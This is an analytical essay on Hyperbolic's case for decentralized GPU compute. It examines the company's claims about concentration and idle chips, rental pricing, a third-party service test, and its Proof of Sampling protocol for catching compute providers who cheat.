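# Hyperbolic's case for open-access, decentralized AI compute

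## The company and its claim that open models are not enough

Hyperbolic is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power, or "compute", for artificial intelligence. It mostly rents time on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Customers can pay by use, reserve a cluster of chips for longer, or pay Hyperbolic to run a trained model for them, which is called inference. The company profile in AI Engineer's *Hyperbolic* lists three Nvidia chips, including the widely rented H100, and describes a business that connects customers to outside suppliers around the world.

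Jasper Zhang and Yuchen Jin started Hyperbolic in 2022. Zhang had finished a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley in two years, then worked at the trading firm Citadel Securities and at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Jin had done doctoral research in AI and worked at Microsoft Research. They started the company after many of their friends failed to get enough GPUs to run their models, according to *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round* (McGrath, 2024). They planned to buy unused time on chips in data centers and private machines and sell it to developers. They also planned to add the company's own blockchain later (a ledger that many computers share), with a token that customers would pay with and suppliers would earn.

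Much of Hyperbolic's early money came from investors who already believed in decentralization. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hyperbolic Labs raises $7M for its blockchain-based AI network* (2024), Polychain Capital and Lightspeed Faction led the first large round, in July 2024, and Bankless Ventures, Balaji Srinivasan and Polygon's Sandeep Nailwal joined. All are familiar names in cryptocurrency. Polychain and Variant, another crypto fund, led a $12 million round that December. In October 2026, Hyperbolic announced $30 million from a quite different group of investors, bringing its total to about $50 million. Walden Catalyst, the venture firm that Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan co-founded, led the group, which included Dell Technologies Capital and General Catalyst. By then the company talked mostly about making GPU capacity easy to trade, and much less about decentralization.

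### The slogan and the stories behind it

Hyperbolic's original case starts from the line "Open source does not mean open access," which heads the mission statement in its *Computing Power for All*. "Open source" is the field's loose term for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. "Open access" is Hyperbolic's own term for being able to run and adapt a model in practice, which requires affordable compute as well as the weights.

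Four stories follow the slogan. A Stanford postdoc could not afford the thousands of GPUs that experiments on large language models required. A Berkeley professor struggled to find a suitable machine for research on confidential computation, which keeps users' data hidden from the company that processes it. A startup gave up on training its own model once it saw how quickly renting machines would use up its cash. A developer who had built a search app on OpenAI's models had to restrict users because of OpenAI's prices and its cap on requests. Hyperbolic names none of these people, so outsiders cannot check the details, though the stories are easy to believe. In Hyperbolic's post on its $12 million round, Jin gives a similar first-hand account of colleagues who stalled or dropped projects because they lacked GPUs.

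The four stories differ in ways that matter for the argument, though the company draws the same moral from all of them ("Different people, different projects, same story"). The postdoc and the startup were held back by price, and the professor needed a particular kind of machine. The developer already had access to a model but was restricted by its owner's terms. A good published model, hosted cheaply by somebody else, might have completely solved the developer's problem, but it would have done very little for the postdoc.

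None of the four shows by itself that concentration was the cause, either. Chips could be scarce and expensive even in a market with a hundred equal sellers, and a postdoc who needed thousands of them would still go without. Researchers' lack of compute supports Hyperbolic's claim that a few companies hold too much of it only if the dominance of large data centers keeps usable capacity out of reach. The company asserts that it does, and cites idle machines as proof.

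Hyperbolic objects to concentrated power over AI as well as to price. This second objection is about ownership, so cheaper GPUs would not settle it. In its April 2024 manifesto, Hyperbolic (2024) rejected a future in which AI is "the dominion of the few". In a profile of Zhang the next month, Hyperbolic (2024) quoted the founder's belief that AI's future "should not be controlled by a small group of people". Zhang told McGrath much the same that December, saying that innovations of this importance ought to belong to human society.

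It helps to pull the case apart into three claims:

1. Concentrated compute shuts people out.
2. Outsiders cannot check what concentrated providers do.
3. A decentralized network would cure both problems.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. If Amazon halved its GPU prices, many more people could run models, but they would be no better able to tell whether Amazon had run the model they paid for. A provider could also make itself accountable by attaching a proof of correctness to every answer, yet charge more than most people could afford. Someone could also accept both complaints and still prefer a different remedy, such as public supercomputers or antitrust action.

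The word "decentralized" also needs clarifying, because it can describe who owns the chips, who operates the network, or who makes the network's rules. Buying spare GPU time from many owners decentralizes only the ownership. A company can rent from a thousand suppliers and still decide alone who gets an account, what it costs, and what the customer may do with it.

### What it takes to run a published model

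The slogan's central point is one that anybody can test with a little arithmetic. Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024 and which, according to the company profile on YesPress, Hyperbolic began hosting the next month. The model has 405 billion weights. Hyperbolic ran it in a format called BF16, which spends 2 bytes on each:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A researcher can download Llama 3.1 405B for free, but a standard server, which costs as much as a house, is too small to hold it. The server has eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. The model's weights take up more than 800 GB, so they fill ten chips and part of an eleventh before the model processes any text.

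The model needs less memory if each weight is rounded to fewer than 2 bytes. At 1 byte per weight, it takes 405 GB and fits on one server. At half a byte, it takes about 203 GB and fits on three H100s. Rounding can reduce accuracy, and YesPress credits the popularity of Hyperbolic's version to researchers who wanted the full-precision model, but plenty of users would have accepted lower accuracy in exchange for needing less hardware.

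Two years later, growth in model size has outpaced the savings. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, is among the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3. It has 2.8 trillion weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At 2 bytes each, they take up 5,600 GB, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s and require nine servers.

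K3.1 Pro doesn't have to be run that way. Moonshot made it from Kimi K3, which was trained to work with most of its weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's published files at 1,561 GB. At 80 GB of memory per H100, holding them takes 20 H100s, which means three servers. Llama 3.1 405B needed three H100s at roughly the same compression.

K3's design only partly helps with this. The model consists largely of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that 16 of them work on any one token (a word or piece of a word). This saves a great deal of calculation but no memory, because the next token may use a different 16, so all 896 have to stay in fast memory.

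The chips also need memory beyond what the weights take up, to hold the text they are processing and to serve many users at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced those at more than 17 million yuan (around $2.4 million) and put their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. The article compares the release to a three-star restaurant giving away its recipes to people who can't afford its kitchen.

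These points support Hyperbolic's case, but 快刀青衣 concludes that a small business should pay for access to a hosted model instead of buying the hardware to run one. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, about a third of the price of comparable closed models, and the article estimates that a small firm would likely pay between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. At 20,000 yuan a month, the money for the hardware would cover 70 years of use. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* similarly advises scientists that they can use open-weight models without buying expensive machines, because several providers host such models and sell access over the internet.

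Hyperbolic is one of those providers, so it can hardly mean that everyone must own a rack of H100s. A weaker reading of the slogan is defensible: what the public can do with a published model depends on who owns the chips and on what terms they sell access. For example, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights did widen access, since it allowed other companies to serve K3 on their own chips.

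Hosted access has limits for researchers like the Stanford postdoc. Someone who can only send questions to a model cannot fully retrain it or study its internal workings. That requires running the weights for weeks on chips they control. Some barriers remain however much compute is available. K3's license, for example, puts extra conditions on outside companies that sell access to the model once they pass a certain revenue or number of users.

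### The case in Washington

Zhang turned the argument into political requests after Donald Trump picked the venture capitalist David Sacks as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. In an open letter to Sacks, published by Hyperbolic, Zhang wrote that a handful of providers dominated more than 90% of AI compute. Zhang gives no source for the figure and does not say whether it covers all AI chips or only those for rent, so it is weak evidence.

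Zhang asked for three things. One was support for decentralized GPU networks, through grants for putting underused chips to work, research on scheduling jobs across them, and trials by federal agencies of open GPU marketplaces "like Hyperbolic's". Another was rules on verifiability and privacy that would encourage protocols for confirming that an AI's output has not been tampered with. Zhang offered the company's own protocol, Proof of Sampling, as a working example. The third was open access, through a "National AI Access Fund" for researchers and startups and official backing for open-source development.

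The requests track the three claims fairly closely, but they would help Hyperbolic to different degrees. A federal trial of GPU marketplaces would send business to companies of its kind and to few others. With an access fund, a university could spend its grant at Hyperbolic, or at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the giant cloud companies known as hyperscalers. If the aim is to get compute to the postdoc, the fund does it most directly, and people can support it without taking a position on decentralization.

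Hyperbolic endorsed the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, and picked out two passages. In one, the plan praises open models because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider. In the other, it notes that large-scale compute often requires long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. This is Hyperbolic's exclusion claim, and its appearance in a government plan helps the company's case by showing that support for the claim extended beyond crypto investors by 2025. The endorsement omits the rest of the case. It doesn't mention checking providers' results or a small group controlling AI, and it offers flexible rental terms where the letter to Sacks had offered a decentralized network. The plan is also about American dominance in AI, yet the two models Hyperbolic held up as equal to closed ones, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi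 K2, are both Chinese.

### Hyperbolic beside other advocates of openness

The usual argument for open-source AI is that publishing models spreads their benefits. For example, *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*, a paper on medical uses, argues that people and institutions anywhere can use published models, and can also run them locally if they have sufficient computational resources. Hyperbolic's case focuses mainly on whether people have those resources.

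David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West also made this point in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They grant that openness can offer transparency and let others reuse and extend a model, but they argue that it doesn't reduce the concentration of power in the industry, because a few large companies still control the compute, the data and the main development tools. They also warn that relying on open AI alone could make matters worse. Hyperbolic could agree with the argument up to this point.

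The disagreement is over how far the concentration extends. Hyperbolic objects chiefly to concentration among the cloud companies that rent out chips. Widder, Whittaker and West also look at chipmaking, which Nvidia dominates. A marketplace that gathers H100s from many owners does not reduce that dominance. Jin can reply that Hyperbolic's inference software also runs on chips from AMD, Intel and Apple. That is a start, but the chips listed for rent in the AI Engineer profile are all Nvidia's.

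Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote about the problem from the perspective of open science in July 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he complains that a handful of private companies now decide who may work at the frontier, while universities that produced much of the underlying research cannot access the systems built on it. The essay also gives a better example for Hyperbolic's accountability claim than any in Hyperbolic's own early writing. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that it had assumed the decision was its to make.

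Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution with frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and staff, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. He explicitly rejects unconditional openness and takes seriously the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Hyperbolic's founding texts do not discuss. He is also more direct about scale. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and he concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs. Renting spare GPUs by the hour may be useful to a startup, but it is far from a project of that kind.

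Hyperbolic adds to these critics' arguments a mechanism that a company can build without waiting for a legislature or a donor. It proposes to find unused chips, pay their owners, check the work and sell the result. It is also the only one of the three whose remedy is its own product. That commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and a firm with paying customers has at least exposed its theory to failure, but it is a reason to check whether the remedy follows from the problem. Researchers who lack compute need more of it from whoever can supply it at a price they can pay, so Hyperbolic has to show that its marketplace meets that need better than an ordinary cloud company with a generous academic discount.

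## Idle chips, prices and a shared market

Hyperbolic argues for a marketplace because it sees the poor distribution of GPUs as a bigger problem than scarcity. A few large providers hold most of the compute and charge high prices for it, while many chips elsewhere sit idle for much of the day. A marketplace that found and rented out the idle chips could get compute to more people without waiting for new data centers. In *Investing in Hyperbolic*, Walden, Barabander and Gorman gave a similar reason for the crypto fund Variant's investment, writing that GPUs only appear scarce because their supply is "dispersed and uncoordinated".

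Zhang made the argument in a 2025 conference talk titled "Why We Don't Need More Data Centers", but qualified the title at the start. According to the transcript in AI Engineer's *Why More Data Centers Aren’t Enough*, Zhang said new data centers were important and objected only to relying on them alone, partly because they take so long. Zhang cited a seven-year wait to connect a 100-megawatt site to the grid in Northern Virginia, and a forecast that the US would be more than 15 gigawatts short in 2030 even if every planned site opened on time.

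The company has not always kept that qualification, but the milder claim is the one worth testing. When it launched its new website, Hyperbolic wrote in a post that Zhang also signed, "We already have enough GPUs." That is hard to reconcile with the talk, in which Zhang expected the need for data-center capacity to rise from 55 gigawatts to 290 by 2030. The 22% annual growth that Zhang quoted would give only about 150 gigawatts after five years, but even that is nearly triple.

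### Who owns the chips

The closest independent estimate of concentration is lower than the unsourced 90% in Hyperbolic's letter to Sacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. The estimate relies on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, so it could be off by several points, but it shows the growing concentration that Hyperbolic complains of.

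Epoch AI stresses in *AI Chip Owners* that owning chips is different from renting them out. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch compiled its estimates, so customers could not rent its chips. Google divides its chips between its own AI lab, its products and outside customers. OpenAI owns very little hardware and rents a great deal. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of it.

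The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If the five giants owned 71%, others owned over 4 million that a marketplace could look for, though these include chips in China and those that smaller cloud companies already rent out.

Market shares in cloud computing are lower still. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. The figures cover ordinary storage and software hosting as well as GPUs. SpaceX had reached 3% and the GPU specialist CoreWeave 2%, so newcomers can enter the market, at least if they have billions to spend.

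The best evidence for Hyperbolic's complaint comes from *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), a report by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). It put Microsoft and Amazon at 30–40% each of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google at 5–10%, for a combined share of at most 90%. The CMA also found that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Part of the reason is that providers charge customers to move their data out, so a company that can't afford to leave Amazon would gain little from a cheaper marketplace.

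Some of the CMA's findings fit Hyperbolic's case less well. The regulator saw little sign so far that AI had changed competition in the cloud, and found that AI chips had few customers, mostly model developers. It also found that larger providers have lower average costs, whereas Hyperbolic hopes to undercut them with chips from many small owners. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider special powers over Microsoft and Amazon. The law firm Steptoe reports that the CMA later accepted voluntary commitments.

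A handful of companies do hold most AI compute, then, but the documented share is nearer 70% than 90%.

### How much of it sits idle

Hyperbolic's biggest numbers are for personal computers, the least useful hardware. In its mission statement, Hyperbolic counts over two billion of them, most idle for more than 19 hours a day. It cites Worldometer's "Computers Sold" for the number of machines and a field study of computers' energy use for the hours. Even if both numbers are right, they matter little for AI, because most PCs have no GPU that could run a large model.

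Hyperbolic also says that when the Ethereum blockchain stopped paying people to run calculations on GPUs in 2022, it left idle the equivalent of 10 million RTX 3090s, a high-end gaming card. It gives no source, but the figure is about right as a measure of mining power, because the network made roughly 1,000 trillion guesses a second at its peak and one RTX 3090 makes about 100 million. Many of the actual cards were smaller, though, and had too little memory for large models. Their owners had also had two years to sell them to gamers or put them to other uses by the time Zhang wrote to Sacks.

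Even a real RTX 3090 is a poor substitute for an H100. It has 24 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, so the 810 GB version of Llama 3.1 405B would need 34 of them. If those cards sit in 34 different homes, each card has to pass its partial result to the next over the internet to produce one token. If each handover takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about a second, and a 300-word answer takes more than five minutes.

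Training across homes is harder, because the machines have to exchange much more data. In the simplest method, each machine works on different text, and then they all average their proposed corrections to the weights. For a small model with 7 billion weights, at 2 bytes per correction, each machine has to send about 14 GB at every step:

14 GB = 112 gigabits; 112 gigabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 1,120 seconds

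Moving the corrections for one training step takes almost 19 minutes on a good home connection, and a training run has thousands of steps. Direct links between the chips in an H100 server can move the same data in a few hundredths of a second. Compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often helps, but home GPUs are best suited to jobs that fit on one card.

The idle capacity that matters is therefore in data centers. Zhang puts it at 80%, but has used that figure for three different claims. In the talk, Zhang credited Deloitte with finding that companies' GPUs sit idle 80% of the time. In the website post, Zhang wrote that 80% of enterprise GPUs were idle, and a few lines later wondered about unlocking "80% of the GPUs that are being underutilized". The difference matters to renters because if every chip is free for only a few minutes between jobs, average use can be very low while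 there is nothing to rent. AI Engineer notes that Zhang did not specify which GPUs the estimate covered or over what period, so the estimate doesn't show how much capacity a marketplace could release.

Hyperbolic also makes the narrower, more convincing claim that companies reserve data center machines for years, then change their plans and leave the machines unused. The chips in those machines already have power, cooling and fast connections, and they may be available for months at a time. Hyperbolic gave no numbers for this in its early writing, but reports from late 2026 support it.

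### How a rental works

Zhang described how the marketplace connects a customer to a supplier's chips:

1. The supplier installs Hyper-dOS, a small program that works with Kubernetes, which is standard software for managing groups of computers. Zhang said this takes five minutes.
2. The customer asks for GPUs through Hyperbolic's central server, which the company calls Monarch.
3. Monarch sends the request to a supplier that owns suitable machines. Hyperbolic calls the suppliers "barons", and Zhang cheerfully compared the arrangement to feudalism.
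4. The baron prepares the machines and sets up a login over SSH, an encrypted remote connection.
5. The customer logs in and starts work.

The chips belong to many owners, but every request goes through Hyperbolic, which affects who controls the network. The obvious benefit for customers is convenience. Zhang asked the founders in the audience whether they had spoken to more than five suppliers to find GPUs, and offered them one place to compare prices and ratings.

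Zhang also claimed that pooling chips cuts costs by 50–75%, and named the theory behind it, a queueing model called M/M/c, but left out the mathematics. The model describes customers who arrive at random and wait for one of *c* identical machines. Take ten owners with one machine each, all busy 80% of the time. The average wait for a single machine, measured in job lengths, is:

0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

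A customer with a one-day job waits four days on average. If the ten owners put their machines behind one shared queue and serve the same customers, the average wait falls to about five hours, because customers wait only when all ten machines are busy. An owner working alone could match that only by leaving the machine idle 83% of the time. Small owners need idle machines to serve customers promptly, and pooling reduces the number they need.

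Pooling chips has a real advantage, but it comes from the size of the pool, whoever runs it. Amazon's pool is enormous, so it already gets most of the gain. The queueing model also assumes that any job can run on any machine. A training run that needs 1,000 GPUs on one fast network can't use 100 spare chips in each of ten cities. Small suppliers have a good reason to join together, but the model doesn't show that they would beat a hyperscaler on price.

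### The $43.8 million example

Zhang gave the example of a hypothetical startup that reserves 1,000 GPUs for a year. After three months it has a better idea and needs another 1,000 for one month. By month six it has finished training and needs only 500 to run its model. Zhang said a traditional cloud would make it reserve the second 1,000 for a full year too. With Hyperbolic, it could rent them for the month and later resell the 500 it no longer needed. Zhang estimated that this would cut the startup's cost from $43.8 million to $6.9 million.

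Zhang gave no prices or resale terms for this, so the following calculation is a reconstruction. Using 2,000 GPUs for a year (8,760 hours) takes 17.52 million GPU-hours, which cost exactly $43.8 million at $2.50 each. The flexible plan uses 1,000 GPUs for a year and another 1,000 for a month, less 500 resold for seven months, or 6.94 million GPU-hours. At Hyperbolic's advertised $0.99, that costs $6.9 million. Both totals match Zhang's, so Zhang probably used similar assumptions.

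| Plan | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPUs for a year | 17.52 million | $43.8 million | $17.3 million |
| 1,000 for a year and 1,000 for a month, nothing resold | 9.49 million | $23.7 million | $9.4 million |
| The same, with 500 resold for seven months | 6.94 million | $17.3 million | $6.9 million |

By coincidence, the lower price and the flexible plan would each cut the bill to $17.3 million on their own. Both are needed for the sixfold saving. At $2.50, the shorter contract accounts for $20.1 million of the flexible plan's savings, and resale accounts for the other $6.4 million.

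A shorter contract doesn't require a marketplace of idle chips. Even at the highest price in Zhang's comparison, about $11 an hour for on-demand GPUs at Google, 1,000 GPUs for a month would cost $8 million, far less than the $21.9 million for a year at $2.50 an hour. The traditional year-long plan makes sense only if nobody will rent the startup 1,000 GPUs for a month, which can happen in a shortage.

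The price is the weakest assumption. In the website post, Hyperbolic charged $0.99 for "spot" capacity, which it described as less reliable and suited to smaller workloads, and $1.49 for "production-ready" H100s. A startup training on 1,000 GPUs would want the production-ready ones. At $1.49, the flexible plan costs $10.3 million, still less than a quarter of $43.8 million. Resale is also uncertain, because the calculation assumes that someone takes all 500 GPUs at once, at full price and without a fee.

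### A test of the service

Low prices help only if the machines work. Jordan Nanos, Daniel Nishball and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested Hyperbolic for ClusterMAX 2.0, their late-2025 ratings of GPU clouds, and rated it "Underperforming". A new H100 was ready in under 25 seconds, the fastest start they saw anywhere. But it came with an outdated version of PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, and without Docker, a common tool for packaging programs. Then their connections kept dropping and machines went into an "Unknown status". Finally, the system for starting machines failed, and they couldn't create or reach any.

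The reviewers also faulted Hyperbolic for lacking basic security attestation. Still, they called the business promising and thought it could rise to Bronze or Silver quickly if it fixed the main problems. They couldn't tell whether Hyperbolic or the data center behind it was to blame for the failures. Customers of any such marketplace could have the same difficulty, since one company takes the order and another runs the machine. Hyperbolic promised 99.5% uptime, which would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year.

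This was a single trial, run while Hyperbolic still labelled its H100s "beta", so it is weak evidence about the company in late 2026. But it helps explain the low price. In the website post, Zhang conceded that nobody wants to risk a multimillion-dollar training run on an unknown provider, and said the company had spent the past year checking machines and networks. Those checks cost money, and as Hyperbolic does more of them, its costs become more like an ordinary cloud company's.

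### Prices from 2025 to late 2026

Hyperbolic's $0.99 an hour was well below what most people paid for an H100 in 2025. Zhang quoted $2 to $3 at Lambda, a smaller cloud company, and over $9 at Amazon. More than a year later, the smaller clouds were charging much the same. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for completed rentals in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 for prices advertised by 34 providers. The two numbers measure different things, and neither is directly comparable with Zhang's quotes. Still, one might have expected an aging chip to get cheaper, and if many idle H100s were reaching the market, they weren't enough to lower the price much.

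Newer chips became more expensive to rent and then, rather suddenly, cheaper. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that rents for Nvidia's B200 had risen 48% since late August. In late November, SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from at least $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at roughly 23% below the market rate.

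Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to The Information's figures in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The drop was uneven. Elon Musk said large training clusters were still getting more expensive, and H100 rents had not clearly started falling by December. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that they rose in the week to November 28.

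Reports of resale are the best support so far for Hyperbolic's claim about abandoned reservations. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had overcommitted to. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one seller, a well-known startup making tens of millions of dollars a month, had signed up for more chips than it could keep busy, much like the startup in Zhang's example. Only weeks earlier, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) had described all three big clouds as short of capacity. Hyperbolic describes this situation, with spare chips in one place and customers queuing in another, as a failure of allocation.

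The reports don't confirm the 80% figure, however. Brokers' anecdotes can't show what share of GPUs is idle, and much of the new supply had other causes. 财联社 attributes the fall in rental prices partly to new US export controls, which left more chips in the American market, and partly to weaker demand as financing costs rose and data-center construction was delayed. The effect of the extra chips on American prices fits Zhang's qualification that supply matters as well as sharing.

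Hyperbolic is still working on the resale part of its plan. In October 2026 Zhang proposed a market where companies could sell unused GPU reservations. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) notes that this would go beyond Forge, the software the company launched in June. Two exchange operators were planning futures contracts on GPU rents. Because these contracts settle in cash, they could protect a startup against a change in price but still leave it paying for 500 GPUs it doesn't need.

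A glut of GPUs helps researchers who are short of money, but only while it lasts. Walden and colleagues called the supply of GPUs "mercenary", meaning that owners take their chips wherever demand is. They saw this as an advantage for Hyperbolic, since a marketplace with enough customers would easily attract suppliers. But the same owners can leave or raise their prices as soon as someone else will pay more.

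## Accountability: checking results and sharing control

Customers who rent strangers' chips need to know what ran on them, and Hyperbolic argued that customers of the big AI companies have the same problem. Someone who sends OpenAI a question can't see which model answered it. Walden and colleagues asked how a ChatGPT user could tell GPT-4o from the weaker GPT-3.5. Olaf Carlson-Wee, the founder of Polychain, told SiliconANGLE in July 2024 that without transparency, "auditing profit-focused tech giants becomes exceedingly difficult".

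Hyperbolic offered two remedies, a Proof of Sampling protocol (PoSP) to check suppliers' results and "collective governance" to give the community a say in how the network developed. The company worked out the protocol in mathematical detail but left governance vague.

### What customers can find out for themselves

A company that hosts a model can save money by quietly running a smaller one, or by rounding the weights more coarsely than it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers could tell in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of a rounded version did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family, such as Llama, but not reliably its size. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on larger models, but it failed when only a fifth of the answers came from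 the substitute.

Some AI providers have delivered poor service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies' hosted versions of Kimi K2 matched Moonshot's own only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used outside tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. Neither case shows deliberate cheating, but a customer would have had trouble telling whether the cause was a bug or a substituted model.

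### How Proof of Sampling works

Hyperbolic explains PoSP by comparing it to train tickets. If a ticket costs $10, the fine is $100 and inspectors check one passenger in ten, a fare dodger pays $10 a ride on average and saves nothing. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, apply the same idea to AI:

1. A user sends a question to a random server, A.
2. A runs the model and returns the answer with a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the answer changes.
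3. With probability *p*, the protocol picks a second random server, B. Otherwise A collects its reward and the round ends.
4. The user sends the same question to B, which also runs the model.
5. If the two hashes match, both servers collect the reward and the user gets a discount.
6. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on who cheated. A verdict needs two-thirds of them. The cheat pays a fine, and the user gets a refund and compensation.

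A has to answer before it knows whether anyone will check. Zhang and Wang show that honesty is then the most profitable choice for every server if:

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

Here *p* is the probability of a check, *C* is the cost of running the model once, *R* is the reward for an answer, *S* is the fine, and *r* is the share of the network's servers that a cheat controls and could use to hide its cheating.

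A server that makes up an answer saves *C*. With probability *p*(1 − *r*), a server outside its control checks the answer, and the cheating server loses the reward *R* and pays the fine *S*. Cheating therefore loses money on average if *p*(1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*) is more than *C*.

In the paper's example, the reward is 1.2*C*, the fine is 150*C* and the cheat controls 10% of the network:

1 ÷ (0.9 × 151.2) = 0.735%

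Checking fewer than one answer in a hundred would be enough, so the extra computing is tiny. But this depends heavily on the size of the fine. If the fine is only 10*C*:

1 ÷ (0.9 × 11.2) = 9.9%

That is about the same as the inspection rate on Hyperbolic's imaginary train, where the fine is also ten times what the cheat saves.

The main alternatives to PoSP have serious drawbacks. A server can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove mathematically that it ran a model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and each pass produces only one token. "Optimistic" systems accept every answer unless a volunteer checks it and objects. If cheating is rare, volunteers earn too little to keep checking, so a little cheating remains profitable. Zhang and Wang calculate that 0.98% of answers in such a system could be undetected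 frauds, or about one every two days for someone who asks 50 questions a day. PoSP avoids this problem by making the checks automatic.

### Bribes, deposits and accomplices

The formula assumes that a cheating server gains only the fee for work it didn't do. That is reasonable if the server swaps in a cheaper model, but some people would pay to change an answer. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) suggests using verified AI for trading bots and for judging prediction markets, where a false answer could be worth a lot.

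The paper's more general theorem allows for this. If a successful cheat also gains an outside payment *G*, the condition becomes:

p > (C + G) / ((1 − r)(R + S + G))

Suppose an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce. With the paper's other numbers, a bribe of ten cents (100*C*) raises the share of answers that must be checked from 0.735% to about 45%. If the bribe is above roughly $1.35, even checking every answer isn't enough, because one check in ten goes to an accomplice. Larger fines would fix this, but the network would have to know which answers were valuable and demand bigger deposits for them.

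Deposits matter because a supplier who has put up no money can ignore a fine and sign up again under another name. Hyperbolic looked to EigenLayer, a system in which people pledge their Ethereum deposits as security for other services. By February 2025, Hyperbolic had announced that EigenLayer "now integrates PoSP". But EigenLayer did not introduce penalties until April 2025, according to Coinpaprika's *EigenLayer restaking*. Until then, its operators could earn rewards without risking their deposits, which Blockworks' *EigenLayer expands restaking links with Mantle and ZKsync* called a "free roll".

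Collusion is less of a problem for ordinary cheating. In the paper's example, a checking rate of only 1.3% is enough even if one owner controls half the servers. In Hyperbolic's later description of PoSP, "trusted validator nodes" do the checking, which makes it harder for a cheat to get an accomplice chosen. But customers then have to trust whoever picks the validators, a kind of trust the original design was meant to make unnecessary.

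### Honest answers that don't match

The assumption that honest servers give identical answers is the hardest to defend. GPUs round after each addition, and different GPUs add in different orders, so their totals can differ. For example, if a chip keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

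Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosting companies and to copies of the same models that they ran themselves, with randomness turned off. The answers never matched exactly. Under PoSP, mismatches like these would go to arbitration, where the voters' own machines might also produce different answers.

Wrong fines would quickly drive honest suppliers away. In Zhang and Wang's example, an honest server makes a profit of 0.2*C* per answer. If every check ended in a wrong fine, the fines and lost rewards would cost it an average of 1.1*C* per answer, leaving a loss of about 0.9*C*. The server would make a profit only if fewer than about 18% of the checks on its work ended in a wrong fine.

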